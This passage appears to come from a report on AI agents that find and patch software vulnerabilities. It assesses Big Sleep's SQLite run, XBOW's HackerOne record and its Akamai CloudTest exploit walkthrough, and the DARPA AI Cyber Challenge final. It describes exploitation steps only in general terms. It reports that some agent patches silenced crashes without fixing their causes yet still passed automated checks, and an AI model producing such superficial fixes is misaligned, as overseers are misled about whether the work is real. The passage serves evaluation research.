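Little public information exists about XBOW's record on HackerOne since then. *Milestone announcements by young AI applications startups* reports that in early 2026 XBOW was still submitting, freelancers again led the leaderboards, and outsiders could not see exact numbers because most of XBOW's reports were hidden. XBOW was still on at least one leaderboard in July 2026, when a competitor, FireCompass (2026), claimed to have overtaken it in points for critical flaws. Neither source covers how companies responded to XBOW's later reports, so the June 2025 figures cannot be extended to later dates.

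Other companies' results are a poor substitute. HACKBOX's *HackerOne Releases Q4 Rankings* (2026) claims first place for another AI product in late 2025 but gives no outcomes. FireCompass gives outcomes for 150 reports that its agent submitted in one quarter of 2026. Companies had decided on 132 of them and accepted 19, or 14%, compared with XBOW's 49%. Another 58 were duplicates, and counting those as real finds raises the figure to 58%, compared with XBOW's 72%. FireCompass says it had so many duplicates because it paid for only one shift of human reviewers a day, and other hunters filed the same bugs while its reports waited. That is plausible, so the lower acceptance rate is weak evidence about the agent. The ranking is even weaker evidence, because FireCompass says it came third in the US that quarter, on a board restricted to businesses and web applications, with only 19 accepted reports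 at the time of writing.

Pedhapati's *Hacktron vs. XBOW and Aikido* cites a later comparison, done outside HackerOne by the security firm Doyensec, in which XBOW reported 25 flaws in an open-source application and 24 were real. Aikido, a rival that sponsored the comparison, reported 19, of which 17 were real. Pedhapati then ran his own company's product on the same version and counted 27 real flaws out of 31, though he judged those results himself. All three products were tested on the same target, which removes one of the main problems with bounty data. But the comparison covers only finished reports, and XBOW's accuracy could come from its validators as easily as from the agent.

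Prins of HackerOne said in 2025 that agents excelled in volume but struggled with flaws that depend on what a business intends its software to do. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said much the same in November 2026 in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026). HackerOne sells access to human hackers, so it has an interest in saying that agents have this weakness. Sprague also expected routine findings to become harder to earn money from. If she is right, hunters will have less reason to submit easy bugs, and the number of accepted reports could fall even while the agents improve.

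## Published transcripts of single discoveries: Big Sleep and XBOW

HackerOne's records start when an agent submits a report, so they can't show what went wrong before that. Outsiders have to rely on the few runs that developers have described step by step. Google published excerpts from one Big Sleep run in 2024, and XBOW's staff have written accounts of several discoveries since then.

### The SQLite run of 2024

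The clearest early example of recovery by a bug-finding agent comes from Google Project Zero. The run used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now long out of date, so it shows what was possible in 2024 but is weak evidence of what agents can do today.

The team removed trivial and documentation-only changes by hand from a set of recent SQLite changes, then gave the agent the developers' description and the altered lines of code for each remaining change. The change used in the published run was large, and the team describes it as a "non-obvious" starting point.

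The agent began by summarising the change, which affected how SQLite handles search conditions on virtual tables. A virtual table looks like an ordinary table to a user, but program code supplies its contents. The agent thought SQLite might mishandle some of these conditions and named two functions to examine. It then spent several steps reading code, which the published excerpts omit, before adapting a test from the developers' change and running it under the debugger. The program stopped with an error before it reached the code the agent was trying to examine.

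This was the missing-module failure described earlier. The agent named the missing module and also worked out that a replacement test would still need a virtual table, because the suspected flaw concerned virtual tables. It searched the source code for virtual tables that came with the program, found several, and picked one that generates series of numbers. After some more omitted steps, a query on that table crashed the program.

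The run fits the definition of recovery. The evidence is unusually good because the team quotes the agent's messages, puts its own commentary in italics and marks omissions.

The agent recovered well from the failed test, but the discovery also depended on some luck in its choice of replacement table. It was trying to trigger a fault in how SQLite's core handles conditions, and the team calls the agent's idea of this fault "quite vague". The crash came from a slightly different bug, in the code behind the number-series table, which the agent had chosen only as a substitute. If the missing module had been present, the original test would have used another virtual table and probably would not have touched the faulty code. Human researchers have this kind of luck too, and the team notes that studying one bug often leads people to others.

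The team reports that the model commonly went straight to the number-series table because of its extensive knowledge of SQLite, and that in other cases it looked up the available tables first. There was evidently more than one run, and in some of them the agent apparently reached the faulty table without having to recover from a missing module. The post doesn't give the number of runs or how many of them found the bug, so nobody outside Google can tell whether recovery made this discovery any more likely.

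The agent also had very clear feedback. The team's copy of SQLite included debugging checks that stop the program when a value falls outside its expected range. When the query triggered the bug, the program printed the exact condition that had failed. An ordinary release leaves these checks out, so the same mistake would have overwritten the wrong part of memory, perhaps without an immediate crash. The agent reasoned much more precisely once it had this message. It identified the cause, worked out which kind of query would trigger the fault, and wrote a test for that case. The team considered the resulting crash report almost ready to send. An agent that does this well with an explicit error message might do much worse when a failure produces no visible sign.

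The team calls this a "successful run", so the selection problem discussed earlier applies. The cuts create a smaller uncertainty, because the omitted steps may contain failures besides the one failed test that readers see, including some that the agent handled badly before recovering.

### Could fuzzing have found the same bug?

SQLite's developers and others had fuzzed the program for years without finding this bug. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, missed it because it used a version of SQLite without the number-series table. Another fuzzing setup contained older code that did not have the bug. A third covered the right program but seemed to have few users. Most of the earlier fuzzing is therefore not evidence of how hard the bug was to find.

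To find out, the Google team ran AFL, a well-known fuzzer, on the same kind of program that the agent had tested, with starting examples that contained the relevant keywords. AFL had not found the bug after 150 CPU-hours. The team then tried to make the task easier, for instance by adding the keywords to the fuzzer's dictionary. It concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if it started from an example very close to the crashing query. Fuzzers like AFL prioritise inputs that reach new parts of the code, but reaching new code was a poor sign of progress towards this bug.

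A fuzzer makes a huge number of attempts without analyzing why any of them failed, so the result is some evidence that persistence alone was not enough. However, the agent also had the advantage of being able to write valid database queries. Most of the queries AFL produces are malformed, and SQLite rejects them at once. The team acknowledges that AFL isn't the best tool for this kind of input. A language model that wrote thousands of valid queries and ignored all the results might also have found the bug. Glazunov and Brand had compared the agent's forerunner with blind guesses of this sort on small artificial programs, but the SQLite post contains no such comparison.

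As mentioned earlier, the team itself expected a fuzzer written for the specific target to do at least as well as its agent.

### Big Sleep's finds since 2024

Google has since announced many more Big Sleep finds, but with much less detail about how the agent made them.

The best-known is CVE-2025-6965, another SQLite flaw, which Google announced in July 2025. Techzine reports a severity of 7.2 out of 10 and describes the flaw as memory corruption that malicious database queries could cause. Google said that only attackers had known about it.

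People did an important part of the work of finding this bug. According to a Google spokesperson cited in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, the company's threat-intelligence group had found signs that attackers were preparing a zero-day but could not identify the flaw. The group passed these "limited indicators" to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate it. Google would not tell The Record what the indicators were or who the attackers were.

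Joyce (2025), who heads Google's threat-intelligence group, said in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person doing Big Sleep's job would have had to compare two versions of the source code to locate the flaw. This suggests that the staff already knew which program to search, and perhaps that the difference between the two versions was a good place to start. If so, the task resembled the 2024 one, in which the agent also started from specific changes to SQLite.

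A narrower search leaves fewer wrong paths to recover from, though some remain. Google published the result and its background but not the agent's steps, so readers can't tell how many failures came before the discovery. The agent may have gone through many failed tests before it found the flaw, or it may have found it on the first try, either in its first run or after many earlier runs had failed.

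Google's next announcement, in August 2025, listed a first batch of 20 flaws in open-source software. According to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*, they affected a graphics engine, an image converter, a multimedia framework, printer software and the Redis database, among other programs. Google gave all 20 the same priority for fixing, although their likely impact ranged from low to high. As is normal practice, it withheld the technical details because the maintainers had not yet fixed the flaws. TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues* identifies the multimedia framework as FFmpeg and the image converter as ImageMagick.

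Google spokesperson Kimberly Samra told TechCrunch that an expert checked the findings before Google reported them, but that the agent had found and reproduced each flaw "without human intervention" (statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Says Its AI-Based Bug Hunter Found 20* and Dataconomy, 2025). If this is accurate, nobody helped the agent when it got stuck during the successful runs, and the August batch is better evidence of what it can do alone than CVE-2025-6965, for which staff supplied clues.

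The statement covers only the 20 flaws that Google reported, though. Google's vice-president Royal Hansen said they came from a "large scale run", according to iTnews, but neither Google nor XBOW has published how many runs found nothing. Google also has not published how many findings the expert rejected.

The latest official account of Big Sleep's work is Google's *Stronger with every update*, which the Chrome security team published on 30 July 2026. In 2025, Big Sleep found flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code. By mid-2026 it was running every 24 hours on new changes to Chrome, together with CodeMender, another security tool from Google DeepMind. In May 2026 these checks stopped more than 20 flaws, at least one of them critical, from reaching users. Google doesn't say how many of these each tool caught or give a running total for Big Sleep. Its issue tracker has a public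 list of Big Sleep's disclosed finds, but flaws caught before release may not be listed.

The post also reports much larger numbers that have little to do with Big Sleep. Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. That total includes bugs from any source, and outside researchers were also sending far more reports than before. By March, Chrome had received more bug reports in 2026 than in all of 2025. The most striking find in the post, a flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years, came from a separate harness that the Chrome team built around Gemini.

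That harness may give an agent less opportunity to recover than Big Sleep had in 2024. Google says that, as a safety measure, its AI analyses source code "strictly at rest", meaning it reads the code without running it. Such an agent won't see a test stop with an error message. It can still drop a theory when further reading contradicts it, and a second "critic" agent can also correct it. But such a system could also find more vulnerabilities largely through careful reading and the repeated scans mentioned earlier.

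Chrome's release notes don't help to separate these explanations. Google's *Security Fixes and Rewards* (2026), the August notes for an update with 41 security fixes, gives the type and date of several critical flaws but credits them only to "Google". An agent, a fuzzer or an employee could have found them. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* claims "incredible success" for Big Sleep and CodeMender inside the company but doesn't include a record of the runs.

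The 2024 SQLite run therefore appears to be the only Big Sleep discovery with public step-by-step excerpts. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that even a controlled test can mislead if it records only whether the agent passed. For example, an agent may pass by a shortcut or fail because of a limitation in its harness. Announcements of discovered bugs give even less information because they leave out the failures.

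### XBOW's Akamai walkthrough

XBOW has published more about individual finds than Google has. One of its most detailed accounts, *CVE-2025-49493* (Jurado, 2025), describes a flaw in Akamai CloudTest, a tool for testing how websites handle heavy traffic. The flaw let an outsider make the server reveal private files by sending it a message in XML, a common format for structured data.

Jurado, a member of XBOW's staff, reports four approaches that failed before one worked.

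| Approach that failed | What the agent could learn from it | What it tried next |
|---|---|---|
| Simple test messages | The server read the XML but expected a stricter format. One error also showed that the server had tried to open a private file, which confirmed the flaw. | Messages in the correct format, based on the service's own description |
| A message in the correct format, with the test in a part that the server treats as plain text | The server would not act on anything placed there. | Making the file's contents appear in an error message |
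| The error-message approach | No readable contents came back. | Checking whether the server would contact an outside machine, which it did |
| The whole attack in one message | This kept failing. | Splitting the attack into two parts, which worked |

The true number of failures is higher. Jurado mentions that the "first few attempts" failed, that the outside connection took several tries, and that the final version followed "some trial and error", but doesn't say how many failed messages each of these phrases covers.

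Even so, this looks like recovery and not just persistence. The attack that worked combined the error-message approach, which had failed by itself, with the outside connection that the agent discovered afterwards. A run with no memory of the earlier attempts would have had to learn both things again. It is less clear whether the agent diagnosed its failures. The account explains the first two but not the last two, so the agent may have worked out what was wrong or tried variations until one succeeded.

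Most of these failures also came after the agent had found the flaw. The early error message had already confirmed that the flaw existed, and the agent spent the rest of the run showing that an attacker could use it to read a file. In the SQLite run, the agent had to recover from the failed test before it had found a flaw. Both kinds of recovery are useful, but an agent could be good at one and poor at the other. After finding a flaw, an agent has good reason to keep trying, but until then it must also judge whether the target is worth more effort.

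A bigger problem is that Jurado retells the run in his own words, whereas Big Sleep's team quoted the agent and added comments. He explains why the plain-text approach could not work, but the agent may have given that explanation during the run, or Jurado, who knows the subject well, may have added it later. If he added it, the walkthrough shows that the agent changed course but not that it diagnosed the failure.

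The name "XBOW" adds to the problem because it refers to both the company and its agent. When Jurado writes that XBOW changed its approach, he presumably means the agent, but elsewhere he writes that the server contacted "our" machine and that "we" learned which software it ran. He calls the discovery autonomous, and nothing in his account contradicts this, but the account would read the same if a person had made a suggestion during the "trial and error". The post links to a trace of the run, which, if complete, would be much better evidence on both points than the prose.

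Jurado also had a reason to make the find sound important, since his post was part of a series promoting XBOW after it reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking. He calls the flaw critical, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49493* (2025), an entry in the public database run by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 5.8 out of 10, or medium. Severity scores often differ, and this one doesn't measure how well the agent recovered, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with the more dramatic parts of the story. Jurado does concede that the flaw was not complex to exploit.

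XBOW's other walkthroughs have the same strengths and weaknesses. One of XBOW's lists contains eight, written by three staff members (Jurado, Nico Waisman and Alvaro Muñoz), and each title describes a find. Some titles suggest that the agent changed course. In one case, it discovered a database flaw while trying to get around a restriction on visitors from other countries, much as Big Sleep found a different bug from the one it was pursuing. In another, it turned a flaw that returned no visible output into a way to read files. XBOW credits a find in Salesforce software to "methodical testing and creative parameter combinations". That could describe an agent that learned from each result, or one that tried a long list of combinations until one worked.

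### Comparing the 2024 and 2025 accounts

On the surface, recovery became longer and more varied. The 2024 SQLite excerpts show one failed test, one diagnosis and one change of plan. About eight months after Google published them, Jurado described at least four failed approaches and a final attack that combined one of them with the outside connection that had already worked. If Jurado's account is accurate, agents in 2025 could recover from several failures in a row on a real target.

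However, the two cases differ in almost everything else. Big Sleep had SQLite's source code and a debugger, while XBOW's agent examined a running website and had its own server that could detect outside connections. The developers, harnesses and kinds of flaw also differed, and Jurado doesn't name the language model behind the XBOW run. A website that returns a new error for every message gives an agent more chances to fail and try again. Gemini 1.5 Pro might have recovered four times on the Akamai server with XBOW's tools, and XBOW's agent might have needed only one recovery on SQLite.

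Editing also makes the number of failures hard to compare. Google's team cut stretches of its run, so the one visible failure is a minimum. Jurado condensed some failures into a phrase. A less edited version of the SQLite run could show as many failures as the Akamai one.

Companies also choose which successes to publish. A run in which everything works at the first attempt is less interesting to write about, so published cases probably contain more recoveries than typical successful runs. This effect grows as a company collects more successes. Google presented the 2024 SQLite bug as Big Sleep's first real-world find, so it had no other finds to choose from, although it could still choose among the runs. By mid-2025, XBOW had hundreds of accepted reports to choose from.

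In the 30-step illustration, an agent that fails at one step in ten and recovers from half of its failures makes an average of 1.6 recoveries per successful run. If its developer picks the run with the most recoveries out of 100 successful runs, that run will contain about five. A reader who saw an average run from one year and a run picked this way from the next would think that an unchanged agent had improved threefold. Real selection is surely less extreme, because companies also choose finds for the fame of the target or the severity of the flaw. But the comparison between SQLite and Akamai rests on only two runs, so selection could still distort it.

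More walkthroughs of the same kind would not solve this problem, because they would still be chosen successes from different targets, with no failed runs for comparison. Walkthroughs are better suited to showing what agents can do. The SQLite run showed in 2024 that an agent could diagnose a failed test on real software, and this would remain true even if agents later failed to do so elsewhere.

A fairer comparison would give a current model the same SQLite code, starting change and tools, and publish every run from both models. Google is probably the only organisation that could do this exactly, since it has Big Sleep's original harness and records. Even then, the SQLite bug, its cause and the query that triggers it have been public since 2024, so a current model may have learned the answer in training. If so, it would have few failed attempts to recover from.

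## Finalist systems in the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

Unlike a company publishing a walkthrough, the teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) could not pick their best run. In the 2025 final, seven systems worked on the same software under the same spending limits, and nobody could help them once scoring began. The organisers knew which flaws they had planted, so the results also include the ones the systems missed. The finalists found and patched a much larger share of the planted flaws than the semifinalists had a year earlier, and all seven harnesses included ways to recover from failed patches. Those recovery methods may have contributed to the improvement, but several other changes could explain much of it.

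### The scored round

The scored round began on 26 June 2025, six weeks before DARPA announced the winners. It lasted about 143 hours and had seven phases, according to Zhang and colleagues, who studied the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems. Several of these researchers had competed in the final or helped to run it, which gave them unusually good access but also an interest in how the systems are perceived. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

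Each scored challenge was a real open-source program with at least one fuzzing harness. The 48 challenges came from 24 projects and contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, using old bugs as inspiration, so that language models could not have seen them in training. Systems had to search an entire codebase in 16 challenges and check a set of recent changes in the other 32, a narrower task much like Big Sleep's search of SQLite. *ATLANTIS* gives the time limits as 12 hours for a whole codebase and six for a set of changes, with up to eight challenges open at once.

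The scoring rewarded speed and accuracy, but it penalized wrong submissions only mildly unless a system made many of them. A system lost almost none of its points on a challenge if 90% of its submissions were correct, and 13% if only 40% were, so a team could guess sometimes without losing many points.

The ban on human help applied only to the scored round. The finalists had most of a year to prepare, including three unscored exhibition rounds on similar challenges in April, May and June 2025. Engineers could see where their systems failed in these rounds and repair the systems before the final. The final therefore shows how the systems handled, on their own, only the failures that people had not already removed.

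### Reconciling the published figures

DARPA reported that the systems found 86% of the planted flaws in the final, up from 37% in the semifinal, and patched 68%, up from 25%. The counts behind these percentages come from the agency's two announcements and from Andrew Carney, DARPA's manager for the competition. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney said that the systems found 22 of 59 flaws in the semifinal and patched 15.

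| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Competing systems | Nearly 40 | 7 |
| Open-source projects | 5 | 24 |
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one system | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one system | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 or 25 |

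DARPA describes the final's 68% patch rate as a share of the flaws that the systems identified, but the counts show that it is a share of all planted flaws. The distinction matters for recovery because the finalists used their most explicit recovery loops to patch flaws they had already found. The share of found flaws that the systems patched rose from 68% in the semifinal to 80% in the final, while the share of all planted flaws that they patched rose much more, from 25% to 68%. The systems found only 22 flaws in the semifinal, so the smaller gain could easily be chance.

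Some accounts give lower percentages for the final because they use the original count of 70 planted flaws, which DARPA later corrected to 63 without changing the other counts. At the award ceremony, Carney reported that 54 of the 70 flaws were found (77%) and 43 were patched (61%). *ATLANTIS*, the winning team's report, still uses 70, so it gives Team Atlanta's 43 finds as 61% of the total. The corrected figure is 68%.

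The number of real flaws is less certain. DARPA announced 18, six in C code and 12 in Java, while Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects. The difference of seven matches the reduction in planted flaws, so the organisers may have reclassified seven planted flaws as real. However, if the systems had found those seven, the number of planted flaws found should also have fallen, and DARPA says it stayed at 54. The count of 25 is probably more reliable, since the study used the competition's full database and DARPA made its announcement while it was still informing the affected projects.

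These totals combine the results of several systems. Team Atlanta found the most flaws, 43, and the median finalist found 28. Running seven different systems on each target raises the number of flaws found, much as running one agent repeatedly does.

### How the harnesses handled failure

All seven systems produced patches in a loop. When a system had a proof of vulnerability (PoV) for a flaw, a language model proposed a change to the code. The harness rebuilt the program, reran the PoV to check whether it still caused a failure and, in six systems, ran the project's own tests. If the patch failed, the harness sent feedback to the model, which then proposed another. Four systems also had a separate component that worked out the cause of the flaw before the model wrote any patch.

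Five systems added a step called reflection, in which a language model examines failed attempts to learn from them. Buttercup, built by Trail of Bits, used a dedicated agent for this. One agent diagnosed the flaw, another chose a strategy for fixing it and a third wrote the patch. When the harness detected a failure, the reflection agent analysed what had gone wrong at each stage and told the others how to correct it, and they changed their approach. This comes very close to the definition of recovery, but the work was divided between the harness and several agents, whereas in the SQLite run a single agent had to do all of it.

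Other designs are harder to classify. Lacrosse started with cheap language models and moved to more expensive ones if they failed. This can be recovery if the stronger model has access to what the weaker one tried, but otherwise it is a restart with a better model. Zhang and colleagues report that Lacrosse used failed patches to refine its analysis of the flaw, so some information carried over.

The team called 42-b3yond-6ug gave the same patching agent 16 combinations of settings, which varied how random the model's output was and what information it received, including how many failed patches it saw. If the agent did better when it saw more of its failures, that would be direct evidence of learning from them. However, a fault in the team's system blocked most of its patches, so its final results are weak evidence of which settings worked.

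In five of the systems, the harness could also reuse a failed attempt to find a flaw. When a language model wrote an input that did not trigger the suspected flaw, the harness could pass that input to a fuzzer. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison based on interviews with the teams before the results, describes this arrangement in Theori's system. An input that gets close to the flaw may need only a small change, and a fuzzer can try many small changes quickly. This is more than a restart because the fuzzer builds on the failed input, but neither the model nor the fuzzer has to identify why the input failed.

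Four of the systems also asked a language model to write an input when fuzzers could not get past some part of a program. In three, fuzzers supplied information that guided the models' own attempts. If such a system finds a flaw after several of these exchanges, it has clearly recovered from failed attempts, but a count of flaws doesn't show whether the fuzzer or the model was responsible.

The team All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain relied more on running many agents. According to Trail of Bits, the team ran thousands in parallel to compensate for their unreliability, and used fuzzing only when the agents failed. A system with that many agents can succeed often even if few of them ever recover from a failed attempt.

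### A failed patch in Atlantis

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, provides the most detailed example of the patching loop. Of its several patching agents, MultiRetrieval submitted patches for the largest share of the flaws it attempted. It runs the PoV to obtain a crash report, reads the report, requests the code that seems necessary, and writes a patch. The harness then tests the patch in an isolated copy of the program.

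If the program no longer compiles with the patch, the harness labels the patch "uncompilable" and returns the result to the agent. The agent analyses the problem, makes a new plan, requests more code if necessary and writes another patch. If this one compiles but the PoV still works, the harness labels it "vulnerable" and the agent tries again. A patch that stops the PoV is "plausible", and the harness then runs the program's tests, which may uncover a new problem. The loop ends when a patch passes everything or the agent has used ten evaluations. The original crash uses the first evaluation, so the agent can test up to nine patches.

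The agent keeps the whole exchange in its context, the text the model can process at one time. This lets it learn from earlier failures, but the team found that it sometimes ran out of room before it produced a valid patch. Prism, another agent in Atlantis, addresses this with separate groups of agents for evaluation, analysis and patching. After a failure, one group writes a report on what went wrong, and the next group receives that report instead of the full history. The agent that writes the patches also tracks earlier attempts to avoid repeating them.

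#### Retries in the final

Team Atlanta's postmortem gives a rare count of retries in real use. Atlantis had 45 distinct flaws to patch and could not produce patches for two of them. For the other 43, it submitted 48 patches, of which 42 passed the functional tests and six failed. The failures involved only three flaws. Atlantis fixed one on the second attempt and one on the third, and failed three times on the last.

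Forty of the 43 flaws needed only one submission, and Atlantis recovered on two of the other three. Three cases are far too few to estimate a recovery rate. The submission counts also leave out most of the failures, because an agent could test several bad patches in its own loop before Atlantis submitted anything. The 40 first-time successes may therefore include many uncounted recoveries.

Even the two visible retries may not have been recoveries by an agent. Atlantis ran its agents in parallel and took the first valid patch from any of them, so a later success could have come from an agent that had learned from the rejection or from another working independently. For one of the two flaws, the surviving logs don't show which agent succeeded. For the third flaw, the postmortem reports that all three patches failed, but its breakdown by agent lists the flaw as repaired by an agent called Martian.

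Using several agents clearly helped. Atlantis produced patches that passed the tests for 42 flaws, while MultiRetrieval produced them for 29, counting only the logs that survived. The team saw the same pattern in an internal trial on 22 flaws, assembled after the agents were finished. MultiRetrieval fixed 20. Martian and another agent both fixed one of the two it missed, although each did poorly overall. The other was fixed by Aider, an open-source coding assistant that doesn't go through repeated rounds of feedback as MultiRetrieval does. A fresh attempt by a simpler agent can evidently succeed after a more elaborate agent has failed to recover.

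An earlier trial suggests something similar. On 34 flaws from the third exhibition round, Aider fixed 18 without a loop for testing and refining its patches. SWE-agent, which has such a loop, fixed 17, so a loop alone was apparently not enough to beat a coding assistant without one. Team Atlanta's own looping agents fixed between 27 and 34, but they had an advantage because the team had continued to develop them after these flaws became public.

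#### What people fixed beforehand

Some of the agents' success depended on people diagnosing their failures before the final. Team Atlanta describes an experiment on a semifinal flaw in the web server nginx. Aider kept writing patches that did not compile because it had not looked up two definitions elsewhere in the code. Without them, its patches compiled in only 5 of 20 attempts. When the team made sure Aider had both definitions, its patches compiled far more reliably. The team concluded that agents need to fetch missing code, and built MultiRetrieval to do this.

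The existing agents kept writing incomplete patches for another nginx flaw. Their patches removed the immediate memory error but let the server continue with an invalid request, because the crash report covered only the memory error. In response, the team built Vincent, a new agent that first lists the rules a program is supposed to follow and then tries to repair it.

In both cases, the engineers recovered from the failure, not the agents. The improved agents may simply have made fewer such mistakes in the scored round. Similarly, after seeing patches fail because Java import statements were missing, the team gave Martian a small tool to add them. The tool reduces the number of failures but doesn't change the agent's ability to recover from one.

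### When a bad patch passes

This kind of loop can recover only from failures that its checks detect. Zhang and colleagues ran MultiRetrieval and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on all 63 planted flaws and had two experts examine every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts rejected 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 patches (46%) and 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%).

Many of these patches stopped the crash without repairing its cause. For example, an agent might respond to an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions. Others introduced new errors. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave some pixels the wrong colour. These attempts registered as successes, so nothing prompted the agent to continue. Someone reading the transcript could mistake such a run for a recovery, like the false passes that XBOW's staff caught.

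The finalists generally did better, perhaps because several had added further checks. Of the patches that counted towards the score, 84% of Team Atlanta's and 79% of Trail of Bits' were correct. All 11 of Shellphish's were correct, although strict filtering and an easier mix of flaws may have contributed, according to the study. Shellphish ran a fuzzer on the patched program for five minutes to find remaining problems. According to the study, the more accurate systems tended to use reflection, post-patch fuzzing or several PoVs per flaw. This is only weak evidence that any of these methods works, because there were just seven systems and they differed in many other ways.

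Checks can also wrongly reject a valid PoV. Some planted flaws caused a crash only after the program had run more than once. The organisers ran each PoV 100 times, but systems that ran a PoV only once discarded valid ones as failures. An agent that receives this feedback will try to recover even though its attempt succeeded.

Poor feedback seems to have limited the systems on other flaws too. Every finalist and both agents in the study failed on the same seven Java flaws. Four of these were endless loops, which leave little trace of where the problem is. Team Atlanta had anticipated this and made its harness record the program's state 30 times during a timeout to give agents something to examine.

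### How much of the result required recovery?

Persistence alone could be enough to find more than half of the planted flaws, without an AI agent. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary parallel fuzzing, without a language model, for up to six hours on each relevant fuzzing harness. In three runs it found 34 of the 63 flaws (30 of the 40 in C code but only four of the 23 in Java). The test was somewhat easier than the competition because the researchers already knew which harnesses could reach a flaw.

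The finalists found 54 flaws, including 22 that this fuzzing missed, so about 32 were within reach of ordinary fuzzing. The 22 are better evidence of what language models added, and the study attributes most of this advantage to the models. Some of these flaws required inputs in complicated file formats, and others could be triggered only under conditions that randomly changed inputs would almost never meet.

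But 15 of the 22 also came with a strong hint, because their challenges identified a set of recent changes. According to the study, the models could read these changes and write an input directly. A model that understands the code well may succeed at the first attempt. The published results don't show how many of the 22 followed a failed attempt, so the 22 are good evidence of skill at reading code but weaker evidence of recovery.

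The patching comparison needs more care because the simple method, MultiRetrieval, also contains a loop. It correctly patched 31 of the 63 flaws with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was available before the final. Claude Code patched 33, and between them the two agents patched 36. The finalists patched 27 of these 36 and another 16 that neither agent fixed. A small harness could therefore do much of what the large systems did. However, MultiRetrieval had three runs per flaw and could write up to three patches in each, so its successes may include first attempts, recoveries and lucky restarts. The study did not run the test needed to separate these, which would give the same model the same number of attempts without telling it about its earlier failures.

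The gains since the semifinal are even harder to interpret, because the models and budgets also changed. Most of the language models that Carney lists as the finalists' favourites, including o3, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, came out after the semifinal in August 2024. DARPA mentions $5,000 in model credits for each team at the semifinal stage, a tenth of the model budget for the final.

The targets also changed. The semifinal used five projects, including the Linux kernel (DARPA, 2024). The final used many more projects but not the kernel, so the two sets of flaws may have differed in difficulty. In the semifinal, a system could earn points for patching a flaw only if it had found the flaw itself. This rule disadvantaged systems that were better at patching flaws than at finding them, and the organisers dropped it for the final. They also adopted OSS-Fuzz as a common foundation, so teams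 no longer had to adapt their systems to each project separately.

Better recovery from failed attempts could explain part of the improvement, but so could fewer mistakes, more attempts, easier targets or another year of engineering. The shorter time to patch doesn't establish better recovery, because systems would also be faster if they got the first patch right more often.

The competition's logs are of limited use for measuring recovery because the organisers designed them for live monitoring and scoring. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the logs cannot reliably show whether a system missed a flaw because of limited capability, rather than an engineering fault or a choice of strategy. Teams chose which records to upload, and Team Atlanta lost some of its entries when unstable servers cut the logs short. Its surviving records show 1,003 candidate PoVs, of which 118 passed verification.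 These figures give some idea of how many attempts lay behind the 43 flaws it found, but they don't show what an agent did after each failure. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future competitions also record intermediate results and decisions, which researchers would need to measure recovery.

### When whole systems failed

Failures outside the agents' loops decided much of the final ranking. The table lists the scores, the counts of correct patches, and the most important faults that Zhang and colleagues describe.

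| Team | Score | Flaws found | Correct patches, out of those counted | Fault in the wider system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 of 37 | Silent failure on one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 of 24 | Stalled after the third phase |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 of 63 | Stalled after the fourth phase |
| All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 of 60 | None named |
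| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 of 11 | Wrong setting for its model budget |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 of 4 | Fault in submitting patches |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 of 3 | Central scheduler ran out of memory |

Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early but then stopped making progress. The most likely explanation in the study is that both had trouble with Wireshark, a large program for examining network traffic. Its 47 fuzzing harnesses took up about 20.9 gigabytes each, or roughly a terabyte in total, which could fill a system's disks. Theori's system also seemed to still be working on a first-phase challenge during the third phase. These explanations are tentative because the records are incomplete.

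Buttercup had an agent dedicated to analysing failed patches. If the study's guess of a full disk is right, that agent could not have helped, because it examined patches and not the machines it ran on. An agent can recover only from failures that its harness reports to it.

Lacrosse fared worst and is an extreme example of persistence without recovery. It never recovered after its scheduler crashed, and its only output in the final was more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw. It identified duplicates by comparing inputs, so slightly different inputs for the same flaw would have looked new. A fault in 42-b3yond-6ug's submission software hid successful work. The team found 41 flaws, nearly as many as the winner, but scored for only three patches.

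Even Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, failed without raising an alarm. On the challenges from Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, it sent regular signals that it was running but apparently did nothing else. The project contained seven of the 63 planted flaws. Atlantis also allowed only 30 minutes per flaw so that it could handle dozens of challenges at once, and building Wireshark used up most of that time. MultiRetrieval could fix one Wireshark flaw in the researchers' laboratory, but in the competition it had too little time left for its loop.

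Atlantis stood out because one failure rarely stopped everything else. The team gave each challenge its own group of machines so that a fault in one group would not bring down the others. It also ran different fuzzers and patching agents side by side, and kept alternative ways of building programs in case one did not work. These measures are mostly redundancy, which let the system carry on even if neither people nor software found out why a part had failed. Zhang and colleagues consider stability the main reason for the gap in scores, and estimate that a system that reliably applied their simple fuzzing and patching methods would have finished in the top three.

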